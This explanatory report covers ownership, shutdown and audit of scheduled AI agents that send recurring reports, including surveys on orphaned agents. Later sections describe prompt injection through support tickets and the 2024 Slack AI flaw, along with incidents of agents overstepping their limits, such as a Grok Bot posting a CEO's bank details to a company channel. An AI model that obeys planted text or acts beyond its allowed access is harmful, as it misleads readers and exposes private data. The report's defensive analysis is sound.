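# Ownership, shutdown and audit of AI agents that send recurring reports

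## What a recurring-report agent is and how it differs from a tool that answers on request

A recurring-report agent is an AI agent that gathers data, writes a report and distributes it whenever a schedule or event triggers it, without a person requesting each report. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of steps with outside tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database, run code or send a message. A run is one execution of the agent, from the trigger to the delivery of its output.

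Offices have long automated reports with scripts and with dashboards that email a chart every week. Large AI companies now sell agents that do this as an ordinary office product, which an employee can set up by describing the job in a few sentences. OpenAI launched its workspace agents on 22 April 2026. One example in its announcement, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), is a Weekly Metrics Reporter, which pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes the summary and shares the report with the team. The announcement also includes a testimonial from the software company Rippling, where a sales consultant built an agent without an engineering team. That agent researches accounts and posts briefs on sales deals to a Slack channel. A testimonial in a product launch is weak evidence that the agent works well, but it does show that people outside engineering can build one.

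Such an agent can keep running after its builder changes jobs or leaves. The organisation then has to work out why the agent runs, whether its reports are right and who may stop it.

### The parts of an agent

We use one invented example throughout. An analyst builds an agent that runs every Monday at 07:00. It reads support tickets through an agent-owned connection (a shared login attached to the agent) and a sales database through the analyst's own login. It then writes a summary with 12 figures, posts it to a chat channel and emails it to 40 people. The analyst leaves the company in March.

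This agent is triggered by a schedule, but an event in another system or a call from another program could also trigger it. One scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can combine all three, so that it runs every night, when a deployment script calls it, and whenever someone proposes a code change. Anthropic rejects schedules that repeat more than once an hour, and a run set for 07:00 can start several minutes late. Microsoft allows shorter intervals, and its *Event trigger overview* gives the example of a trigger that fires every ten minutes.

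The standing instructions are the text that the analyst wrote once and that the agent receives every time it runs. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, they can be in both the agent's general settings and the message that each trigger sends. Microsoft warns that a conflict between the two can cause errors or unexpected results. A reviewer who opens only the general settings may also miss the instructions in the trigger messages.

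The builder picks a model, which does the reading and writing, and gives it connections, the stored logins or keys it uses to reach other systems. By default, a new Claude Code task includes every connector its creator has set up. Anthropic advises removing the ones the task does not need, because the agent can write through them as well as read. Otherwise, an analyst who wanted only a ticket summary might leave her agent able to edit her project tracker.

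Memory is what the agent carries from one run to the next. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), OpenAI's agent keeps separate memories for each ChatGPT user and each Slack channel, and does not share them between ChatGPT and Slack. A correction that a reader types in Slack will therefore not carry over to runs in ChatGPT.

The distribution list comes last. Here it is one channel and 40 addresses, and it may be only a line in the instructions. A builder on OpenAI's platform can add what OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* calls an action constraint, such as a rule that the agent may send email only to addresses at one domain. That rule would keep the Monday report inside the company, but the report would still reach a recipient who has moved to a department with no reason to see sales data.

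### One run, from trigger to delivery

At 07:00 the platform's scheduler starts a run. In Copilot Studio, the trigger sends the agent a payload, which is a short message containing information about the event and any instructions, and the agent chooses its actions in response. In Claude Code, a new session normally opens and receives the saved prompt as its assignment. Anthropic does not count that prompt as live input from the user, so the prompt cannot serve as consent to anything the agent does during the run. The analyst's standing instruction to email 40 people therefore does not mean she has approved this Monday's email.

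The model then decides which tools to use. It fetches the week's tickets and queries the sales database, which logs the query under the analyst's name. How much freedom the model has depends on the product. A Copilot Studio agent chooses from actions its maker has defined, whereas OpenAI's agents can also write and run code. Microsoft recommends fewer than 15 consecutive actions because complex agents can struggle to run longer sequences reliably.

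Once it has the data, the model produces the 12 figures and the accompanying text, then sends them to the chat and mail connections. Posting and mailing are write actions, meaning they change something in another system, so they are a natural point for a product to pause and ask a person. If nothing pauses the run, the report may reach 40 inboxes before most recipients are at work. The platform logs the outcome, but "Succeeded" in Anthropic's run history means only that the session ended without a reported failure. A run can also be labeled "Succeeded" if the network blocked a request or a connector tool was missing.

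### Which human checks disappear

If the analyst had asked a chatbot for the same summary each Monday, she would have decided each time that the team wanted one. She would have seen the text before anyone else and probably noticed a sales total ten times too high. Then she would have chosen whether to send it, and to whom. People don't think of these steps as controls, so nobody is likely to write them down when an agent takes over the job.

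A scheduled script or dashboard subscription also lacks those checks, since no person starts it or previews what it sends. Its safeguard is its fixed logic. Someone other than the author can read the query, and given the same data it computes the 12 figures the same way every week. A reviewer who has checked it once knows what it will do next Monday, at least until the data or the underlying systems change. A script can still send a wrong number for years, but a person can find the mistake in its code.

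The agent has neither kind of protection. According to an OpenAI developer guide, the source system controls when work starts, and the agent controls how the saved workflow runs. An instruction such as "summarise the main changes in support demand" leaves the model to choose which tickets to count and which earlier period to compare them with, and it may choose differently a week later. A reviewer can learn from the instructions what the analyst wanted, but not what the agent did on 9 March. Unless someone has built in an approval step, nobody sees the report before its 40 readers, who get the finished document without the choices behind it.

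A builder can regain some of the script's advantages. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, makers can either specify a flow of actions or give the agent instructions and let it determine the best actions. If an agent keeps failing to call the right action, Microsoft suggests using a flow in Power Automate, its tool for scripted automation. The analyst could use a fixed query to compute all 12 figures and have the model write only the prose. The figures would then be as easy to check as a script's, and the remaining risk would be in what the text claims about them.

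### Whose permissions the agent uses

Under delegated access, the agent acts with a particular person's permissions. OpenAI calls this an "End-user account". OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* gives the example of an agent that reads calendars, where each person who uses it logs in to their own Google Calendar and the agent reads that person's meetings. This works well when someone is present to log in. Nobody is present when the analyst's agent runs on Monday at 07:00, so it uses her stored login to the sales database, and the database's log records its activity as hers. Anthropic tells its users that messages, tickets and code changes a scheduled task makes through their accounts appear as theirs. The agent's access also depends on the analyst's account, which the company will presumably close when she leaves.

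With an agent-owned connection, nobody has to log in during the run. Slack requires something like this because, according to OpenAI, it cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. OpenAI recommends setting up the connection with a service account, which is created for software rather than for an employee, and giving it only the access the agent needs. But the product also accepts a personal account. Everyone who can use the agent can then reach data or take actions with that employee's permissions, even though the connection looks shared. A reviewer who sees "agent-owned" in the settings therefore still has to check which account the connection uses.

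An agent identity goes further by giving the agent its own account in the organisation's directory, with separate permissions and log entries, so a database administrator can tell the agent's queries from the analyst's. Some products offer at least the separate permissions. *Custom Agents security features*, a help page for one such product, describes agents whose permissions are independent of any user's, and adds that people may obtain information through the agent that they could not open themselves. A separate identity therefore does not by itself limit what the agent can reveal.

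Constraints on an agent's requests leave the same gap. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but the mail app can still return a message containing that word in response to a permitted request. The connected account ultimately determines what the agent can read.

### Scheduling, logins and approval in current products

Anthropic sells two versions of the scheduled agent. One is part of Claude Code. Anthropic used to call its tasks routines, and some menus and web addresses still use that name. The other is part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work. *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, also from Anthropic, gives an example close to the analyst's agent, a task that runs every Monday at 9 AM and summarises last week's messages in the team's Slack channels.

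| Product | Where a scheduled run takes place | Whose access it uses | Approval during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | OpenAI's cloud | The builder chooses an end-user or agent-owned account for each app | Write actions ask by default; the builder can turn this off |
| Anthropic scheduled tasks in Claude Code | Anthropic's cloud, or the organisation's own environment | The creator's account and connectors | A second model screens actions; some still wait for a person |
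| Anthropic scheduled tasks in Cowork | Anthropic's cloud, or the user's computer if the task needs a local folder | The creator's connectors | Depends on the approval mode and on each connector's settings |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio triggers | Microsoft's cloud | The maker's credentials; end-user credentials are a recent preview | An unattended run needs actions that require no user input |

Requiring approval works badly for a job that runs while everyone is asleep, and the companies handle this conflict differently. OpenAI sets write actions to "Always ask" by default, but its help guide does not explain what a scheduled run does while it waits for approval. A builder who wants the report out at 07:00 has a reason to choose "Never ask" for posting and mailing. The default is therefore a poor guide to how a particular agent behaves, and a reviewer has to check the agent's actual setting.

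When the Claude Code feature was still called routines, Anthropic documented no approval prompts during a run. Runs in its cloud now normally begin in what it calls auto mode, where a classifier model allows or blocks steps that would otherwise wait for the user. The run still stops for a person when an action matches a rule that requires asking, or after repeated blocks. In Cowork, a task that needs a connector set to "Always ask" may wait for an answer or may finish without that tool, in which case the analyst's readers could get a Monday summary with no sales data.

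Copilot Studio is also changing whose credentials its agents can use. For a long time its triggers could run only on the maker's credentials, and Microsoft warns makers about this before they publish. A Microsoft notice reproduced by the IT firm itelio announced triggers that run on end-user credentials, with a public preview from 30 July 2026. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) lists the related sharing feature for general release in January 2027. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) describes a control, then in development, that lets administrators block agents from using maker credentials. Agents built before these changes may well still run on one employee's login.

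The range of products keeps widening. In July, Revell (2026) reported on a tool with scheduled background workflows in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*. On 29 September OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run continuously, each on its own cloud computer. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* lists recurring work among their uses, and users set rules for when a Dot must ask permission. When nobody has given a Dot a task, it does research through read-only connections (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*, 2026). It is harder to identify what triggers agents of this type, since no single schedule accounts for everything they do.

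### Being able to stop an agent and being entitled to

Vendors use the word "owner" for someone with certain permissions in their software. On OpenAI's platform, an agent's owner can delete it and decide who may edit it. Editors can rewrite its instructions and publish a new version but cannot delete it. In Anthropic's products, an Owner administers the whole organisation and can switch off Claude Code's scheduled tasks for every member at once, although each task belongs to one user's account and is not shared with colleagues. Google lets an administrator suspend a similar agent or cut off its access to Google data.

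None of these powers settles who should decide. In the wider sense an organisation needs, the owner is the person or group able to change, repair and stop the agent. The sponsor is the person or group answerable for why the agent exists and whether it should continue. An administrator who finds the Monday report could shut it down in a minute without knowing that the finance team copies one of its 12 figures into a forecast. The head of support, who asked for the report, may have the right to end it but no means of doing so. While the analyst is still in her job, the difference causes little trouble because she can fill both roles and everyone knows to ask her.

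## Why agents outlive the person responsible for them

When the analyst leaves in March, her employer works through its offboarding checklist. IT closes her account in the directory, the central record of who may log in to what. Someone collects her laptop, and her manager hands her open projects to a colleague. These steps are organized around the person leaving, while the agent that sends the Monday report is made up of a schedule on a vendor's platform, a page of instructions, several stored logins and a list of 40 addresses. Unless the checklist has a line for agents she built, nobody has a reason to look for them.

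Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap. When an employee leaves, IT disables her directory account and cancels her software licences, but the identity system does not search the agent platforms for agents that used her credentials. Obsidian sells software that does this search, and it offers no data for its claim that almost no offboarding process covers agents. The mechanism is still plausible. NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with machine accounts, points out that ownership records, stored passwords and schedulers often have separate administration screens, with weak links to the process that closes accounts.

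Collecting the analyst's laptop usually doesn't stop the agent. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, scheduled tasks in the cloud keep running when the laptop is closed and no device is online. Only tasks that run on the laptop itself stop when IT takes it back.

Obsidian calls an agent orphaned once its creator's or owner's account is closed. That is easy to check by computer, but it doesn't establish whether anyone is answerable for the agent, which is what matters here. If the head of support takes over the Monday report after its creator leaves, the report still has an owner. An agent can also have no one answerable for it while its creator still works at the company.

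### What closing an account does to each connection

Suppose the agent posts to the chat channel and sends its email through agent-owned connections. Six of the 12 figures come from the support tickets and the other six from the sales database. IT closes the analyst's account on a Friday.

| Part of the agent | What it depends on | The following Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The agent platform | Starts the run, unless the platform suspends a removed user's agents |
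| Support tickets | An agent-owned connection with a service account | Works as before |
| Sales database | The analyst's own login | Should fail |
| Chat and email | Agent-owned connections | Work as before |
| Distribution list | A line in the instructions | Still names the same 40 people |

So the report can still go out with half its data. Its contents depend on how the model handles the six missing figures, and the analyst wrote her instructions when both sources worked. The model might state that it could not reach the sales database, leave out the sales figures without comment, or repeat last week's from memory. A complete failure would be easier to catch. If the agent had sent its email from the analyst's mailbox, closing her account should have stopped the emails, and at least one of the 40 readers would probably have asked where the report was.

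The table uses "should" because closing a directory account may not end an agent's access. Closing the account prevents new logins, but the agent platform may already hold an access token, a temporary credential that works until it expires or someone revokes it. Some databases also keep their own list of users and never check the directory. In either case, the agent keeps reading sales data with the access of someone who no longer works there. Obsidian claims that an agent's embedded credentials often remain valid after its creator's account closes, but it reports no test of this. An administrator can check a particular system by setting up an agent under a test account, closing the account and seeing whether the next run still works.

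In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, a third did not know how often their organisation replaced the credentials its AI agents use, and another 9% said rarely or never (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran the survey online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, as the alliance discloses in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*.

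Baron's figures also give a rough idea of which kinds of access are common. Asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, 52% of respondents named an application or workload identity (an account for a piece of software), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose more than one. Only agents that use a human user's identity should break when that person leaves. The others keep their access, which makes their reports more dependable but also removes the one fault that might have prompted someone to ask who owned them.

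An analyst might run an agent under her own login because doing so takes her a minute. Among Baron's respondents, 27% estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's logins takes four or more days of engineering work, and 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that this effort pushes teams towards shared accounts and borrowed permissions.

An agent-owned connection is no safer than a personal one if the analyst set it up with her own account. If she did this for the tickets, that connection would fail along with the one to the sales database when she left. OpenAI gives administrators a single permission for publishing with either personal or shared connections, so they can't allow the better practice of using shared connections without also allowing personal ones.

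Her colleagues may then be unable to repair it. While an agent has an active Slack deployment, only its owner can add or update the apps it uses. A colleague with editing rights could not reconnect the sales database. The quickest fix available to that colleague would be to rewrite the instructions so that the report no longer mentions sales, which would make the gap permanent and harder to see.

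The logs are of limited help. In Baron's survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them, but only 25% agreed strongly. For the Monday report, even a successful trace leads to a former employee.

### What vendors document about a removed user's agents

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with particular instructions and files. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, when a GPT's owner leaves through the normal removal process, the GPT is labeled "unassigned" and passes to a workspace owner, one of the senior administrators, who can review it or give it to someone else. If the creator comes back, they can regain ownership automatically.

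This rule covers the less dangerous case, since a custom GPT usually runs only when someone opens it. The rule also won't apply for long, because OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 for workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP security scheme and for customers with an approved deferral.

Workspace agents can post every Monday with nobody present, but the OpenAI documents where a customer would look do not explain whether an agent's schedule keeps running after its owner leaves, whether the platform keeps the owner's stored logins, or who inherits the agent. *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* covers chats, files, canvas documents, projects and GPTs, but not workspace agents or schedules. According to OpenAI's help guide to workspace agents, editors cannot transfer ownership, but the guide does not explain what happens once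 the owner has gone. OpenAI's security overview does not explain this either. Administrators can delete or unpublish any agent, but they first have to know it exists.

Retention rules can also delete the records that explain an agent but leave the agent in place. On OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans, a leaver's chats and files follow the workspace's retention policy, which may keep them for 90 or 180 days. If the analyst used ChatGPT to work out which tickets to count and why, those conversations could be deleted by the summer. Even if the workspace keeps everything, OpenAI does not show a departed member's conversations to the administrator who inherits her projects.

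Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* says that removing someone from an organisation deletes neither their account nor their data. An administrator who wants both deleted has to ask Anthropic's support staff. The article's stated scope is projects, chats and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of work), so it may not apply to scheduled tasks. Because each of those tasks is tied to one user's account, a customer with many of them should get a written answer from Anthropic, or remove a test user and check what happens to that user's tasks.

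Obsidian says that an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio still appears as active three months after IT disables its creator's account, with nothing to mark it as ownerless. It also claims that the platform has no way to detect this. Obsidian sells the check it says is missing, and Microsoft has been changing how these agents log in, so administrators have good reason to test these claims in their own installations.

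A platform can keep track of agents that have lost their owners. Langdock's *Unassign Agents*, a help page for a workplace AI platform, defines an unassigned agent as one without an active owner. An agent becomes unassigned when someone removes its owner from the workspace or when the company directory deactivates the owner's account. The label helps administrators find the agent and reassign it, but they still have to decide who should take it over.

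### How an agent loses its owner when nobody resigns

A resignation sets off a process, but a move within the company may not. Suppose the analyst moves to the pricing team in March. Her account stays open, the sales login still works, and the Monday report arrives complete. She no longer attends the support team's meetings, so she doesn't hear in May that the team has changed how it classifies tickets. Anyone who asks who owns the report will get her name, but she will say that she used to look after it. No failed connection or checklist has prompted anyone to name a new owner. If the company adjusts her permissions to suit the new job, she may lose access to the sales data, and the agent will lose it too, even though no one changed the agent.

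A reorganisation can leave several agents without an owner at once. When two support teams merge, each may assume the other kept the weekly summary, and the manager who asked for it may now run something else. NHI Management Group lists merged teams, contractors and temporary staff as the cases in which ownership most often becomes ambiguous, and warns that in these cases passing everything to the leaver's manager may not be enough. The group gives no data, but a contractor's manager may work for another company, and a merged team may have two managers or, for a while, none.

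Automatic account closure can also miss contractors. Many companies link ChatGPT to their directory through SCIM, a standard for creating and closing accounts automatically. According to OpenAI's *SCIM integration FAQ*, SCIM does not manage a manually added user unless a later synchronisation picks that user up. A contractor invited manually may therefore remain a member long after the contract ends. Partly for this reason, OpenAI advises customers to decide who will audit the member list periodically.

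Pilots lose their owners more slowly. Obsidian describes agents that teams built for an experiment and left in place, with valid credentials, when the project lost priority. A successful pilot is arguably the harder case. Someone tries a Monday summary for six weeks, a few colleagues start to rely on it, and by autumn the whole department gets its numbers from it. Because nobody decided to make it permanent, nobody asked who would maintain it, and the person who ran the trial may never have considered herself responsible for it after the trial.

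Responsibility can also be missing from the start because several departments each hold a part of it. IT runs the platform and controls the accounts. The support department wanted the Monday report and reads it. The risk team, which checks that the company follows its own rules, wrote the AI policy. Each can truthfully say that its own part is in order, but none is responsible for deciding whether the report should continue.

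The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Aembit found that companies give different departments the main responsibility for deciding how agents log in and what they can reach. Respondents named security (28%), development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) or the identity team (9%), and another 9% reported no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covered the findings under a headline asserting that at most companies, nobody knows. The figures don't support that, because differences between companies don't show that any one company is unsure who is responsible.

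Another question in the same survey was who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. This question is about blame after a mistake, so an organisation could answer both questions confidently and still have nobody to decide that a harmless, unread report should end.

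### What is new compared with older automation

Office automation has often outlasted the people who set it up. Administrators have created service accounts for jobs such as nightly backups, then hesitated to remove them years later because nobody remembered what depended on them. Finance departments have relied on spreadsheet macros, small programs inside a workbook, written by people who had since retired. Software robots, which click through screens as a clerk would, caused the same problem when the employee whose login they used left that job.

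*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) places AI agents in this line. It argues that organisations have spent three decades learning to track what people may access and who is responsible for that access, but never did the same for service accounts, keys and automated workflows. It puts the ratio of these machine identities to human ones at more than 80 to 1, and elsewhere at up to 144 to 1. Obsidian's estimate for large organisations is between 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. Given this spread, the safest reading is that machine accounts greatly outnumber people and that there is no agreed way of counting them.

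Agents make the old problem harder because they need no programmer and can run on a vendor's servers, whereas a macro needed someone who could write it and a computer to run it on. One agent may also combine half a dozen connections that earlier automation would have split among separate jobs, so when someone leaves, some connections can break while the rest keep working.

Scripts and language-model agents differ most in how they fail. A script that loses its database login will usually stop with an error, unless its author arranged otherwise, and readers tend to notice that the report is missing. An agent can carry on with whatever data it still has and write a fluent report that looks much like last week's.

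### How common the problem is

The surveys described here did not count orphaned agents directly. They relied on what people reported about their own organisations, so they miss any orphaned agent the respondent had never heard of. They also group agents that send reports with customer-service bots and coding assistants, so none gives a rate for reporting agents alone. Most of the sponsors sell identity or security products and so have an interest in finding gaps in oversight, and some helped write the questions. Many respondents were describing their own department's work, which gives them a reason to understate those gaps. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

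*Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) is a report from Ivanti, a company that sells IT management and security software. It draws on a survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees, in February and March 2026. Of these, 85% said that every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said that accountability was actually clear. Both answers could be true if someone fills in the owner's name on a form but the person named doesn't know what the role involves.

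The 85% is unreliable because Ivanti uses it for two different statements. The full report and the executive summary both use the wording about owners, but in its press release of 4 June, Ivanti gives 85% as the share of organisations that have AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place. A company can have a policy without having an owner for any of its agents, and without the questionnaire a reader cannot know which statement the respondents answered. The 42% is more reliable, though Ivanti describes it in the press release as clarity about AI decisions in general. Ivanti did not weight the results, and it warns in the executive summary that people may be biased when they rate their own organisations.

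Other surveys differ widely on how many organisations lack clear ownership. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via NHI*, based on a survey for the identity vendor Oasis Security, reports that 51% of organisations have no clear ownership or accountability. The alliance's survey for Aembit found 9% with no clear owner. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey asked about. Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, the consultancy's account of its own survey, reports that only 10% of chief information officers could describe on request the core governance information for every production agent. That is a severe test, since one undocumented agent is enough to fail it, but it is closer to what an auditor would ask for than a general question about whether ownership is clear.

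There is better evidence that organisations have agents their IT departments don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, 41% more than once, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. Respondents most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms (47%). The online survey drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing such agents, financed it and helped write the questions.

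The Cloud Security Alliance's press release presents this as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents now, but respondents reported only that they had found at least one during the year. Whether a team finds any also depends on how well it searches. An agent unknown to IT may still have an attentive owner in the finance department. Obsidian observes that the danger comes when that owner leaves, because no record exists to remind anyone that the agent needs a new one. Obsidian adds that one company found 377 Copilot agents it had not known about, but does not name the company or say how many of the agents had lost their owners.

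Okta, an identity software company, commissioned the research firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026 for its report *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Among the executives, 90% were confident in their organisation's visibility into the AI tools in use. Among the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, ranging from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, and 24% did so regularly.

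The contrast is weaker than Okta suggests. Okta does not pair the executives with workers from the same companies, and every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% does not describe employees in general. The question also covered chatbots and writing assistants, most of which do nothing until someone types. An executive might well know about a tool that nobody approved. Still, 80% of the workers who used unapproved tools said one reason was that using their own accounts was easier, which matters when they leave. If the analyst had built her agent in a personal account, her employer would have no account to close in March and no administrator's console for finding the agent.

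The survey for Token Security is the most useful on retirement because it covered both the beginning and the end of an agent's life. It found that 59% of organisations clearly documented an agent's purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. A small team can delete its agents reliably without a formal process, so the 21% figure may overstate the problem. The 19% figure is stronger evidence because it concerns the outcome, though it measures confidence and not what an inspection would find. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* reports a similar result from the Oasis survey, in which 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. That figure combines creation with removal,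 so it does not show how many of those organisations had rules for setting up an agent like the Monday report and none for ending it.

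## What goes wrong when reports continue without an owner

If nobody retires the Monday report after the analyst leaves, it may be as good as ever at first. Problems start when circumstances change, because the agent still follows the instructions she wrote for the old situation. An owner would probably hear about the change and adjust the agent.

### Plausible figures from a changed source

One of the 12 figures is the number of urgent support tickets. In May, the support team replaces the label "urgent" with "priority 1" and "priority 2". A script that counts urgent tickets would now return zero, and someone would probably ask why. The agent instead treats "priority 1" as the nearest match and counts 40 tickets, down from 95 the week before. It reports that urgent tickets fell by 58%, and it may add that the team seems to be clearing its backlog. But the week also brought 52 priority 2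 tickets, so the true total is 92, almost the same as the week before.

This mistake is easiest to catch on the first Monday after the source system changes. A week later, the agent compares one count of priority 1 tickets with another, so the change looks normal even though the figure is still too low. Anyone looking for such errors later can check whether a sudden jump in a figure coincides with a change in the system it came from.

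Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, describes a similar error. Shalini Dinesh used Meta's assistant, Muse, to organise her son's 13th birthday party, and Muse merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. Nothing crashed, but the list was one child short. Dinesh double-checked it and easily corrected the mistake because she knew whom she had invited, whereas a reader of the Monday report doesn't know which tickets the week's list should contain.

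### A new model under old instructions

AI companies withdraw older models as they release new ones. If an agent's settings name a withdrawn model, its runs may fail, which at least shows readers that something is wrong. If the platform substitutes a newer model instead, the report keeps arriving, but the new model may produce different results from the same instructions.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this kind of change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Models have changed so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to the effect of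 a switch today. The programming result is still useful because it shows that a new version can break an automated process even if its code is no worse. A person could have deleted the marks in seconds, but a program that expected bare code would have failed.

Since the Monday agent's instructions let the model choose the tickets and comparison period, a new model may choose differently. It may well do the job better, but a reader who compares June with May still can't tell whether a change came from the customers or the model.

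Before the switch, the analyst could have run both models on a few past weeks and compared the figures. After she leaves, a notice about the switch may go to her closed mailbox, or to an administrator who doesn't know the report exists.

### How far readers check

The report's 40 readers may not catch a bad figure, because experimental evidence shows that people check less when they have reason to trust the software. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua randomly assigned 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with a higher-quality AI, a lower-quality AI or no AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI.

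Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They designed one business problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with details from interviews to solve it. About 84% of those who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

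These consultants had the source material in front of them and knew that someone would grade their work. Readers of the Monday report usually don't have the tickets in front of them or a reason to open them. They probably check even less, although neither experiment tested people who receive the same report every week. Both experiments also used older AI systems. If newer systems make fewer mistakes, the recruiter experiment suggests that readers may check even less carefully, so the remaining mistakes could go unnoticed for longer.

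An unchecked figure can also spread beyond the report. Nothing in the finance team's forecast shows that one of its numbers came from an agent, and the forecast keeps the old figure even if somebody later corrects the report. Another agent may read the chat channel and pass on a figure that a person in the support team would have doubted.

### Reports that reach the wrong people

The analyst chose 40 people who needed the report in the year she built it. If one in ten of them changes jobs each year, about eight will have moved on after two years. Those who have moved to other departments still get the sales figures, and so may a contractor with an outside email address. They have little reason to complain about an email they can delete. New members of the chat channel may also be able to read every past report.

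An agent can also send a report to an audience that nobody chose. Shane Mac, chief executive and co-founder of XMTP Labs, used two Grok Bots, which are always-on agents from xAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. It was supposed to summarise his finances every month and send the result only to him, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* ("AI posts CEO's finances in company Slack"), an Austrian report based on the technology outlet t3n. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack.

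In a case that became public in October 2026, Mac's personal finances appeared in a company Slack channel under his name. Other executives could see them for about two hours, according to Heute. Mac told the Wall Street Journal that he found out when an employee sent him a screenshot showing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. He had thought his personal and work agents were separate.

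Accounts of what caused the leak differ. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes it to the agents sharing one cloud computer. Heute reports that the finance bot could not reach Slack but could communicate with a bot that could, and that the second bot posted in the executives' channel because of the title "CFO". According to the interview that Mint reprinted, the agent confused chat groups with similar names.

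These explanations may describe different parts of the same failure. A shared computer could explain how the data got from one agent to the other, and a confusing name could explain where it ended up. Mac's statements are harder to reconcile. He first wrote on X that nobody had prompted the post, but later wrote that the agent had mishandled an ambiguous instruction. He disconnected all his personal accounts from the agents for the time being, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

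According to Heute, neither agent had enough access to cause the leak alone, because the one that could read the bank data could not post to Slack, and the one that could post could not read the bank data. A reviewer who checked each agent's connections separately might have approved both. The read-only restriction also worked as intended. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026), Grok's bank connections are read-only, and Grok never receives the customer's bank login. That protected Mac's money but did not limit who could see how much he had.

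The leak from Mac's agents shows how having an owner can help after a report is misdirected. The employee knew whose finances these were and whom to tell, and Mac could disconnect the accounts himself. If the Monday report went to the wrong channel after the analyst left, the person who noticed might delete the post but have nobody to warn before the next run. The leak is not evidence that losing an owner makes an agent more likely to misdirect a report, since Mac's agents had one.

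### Planted text in a source

The Monday agent reads support tickets, and anyone who can open a ticket can put text in front of it. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, so it can treat part of a ticket as an instruction. This weakness is called prompt injection. Someone could use it to make the agent leave out a complaint, add a link or include data that doesn't belong in the report. The altered report would then go to 40 colleagues who trust the sender.

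In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor found that attackers could use prompt injection to get data from private channels through Slack's AI assistant. Slack has since fixed the flaw, according to *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Agents do sometimes recognise hostile text. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* mentions that Grok Bot identified a phishing email disguised as an invitation from its maker.

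Readers are much less likely to notice a missing complaint than an odd link or a misplaced item. Somebody has to compare the report with the tickets to find the omission, and nobody is assigned to do that after March.

### Requests that nobody made

An agent may also do things that its owner never scheduled. NewCore, which sells access control for AI agents, gave its employees Grok Bot accounts and connected the accounts to its work systems through a gateway that checks every request from an agent. The gateway held each request, sent a notification to the owner's phone and rejected the request unless the owner approved it within three minutes.

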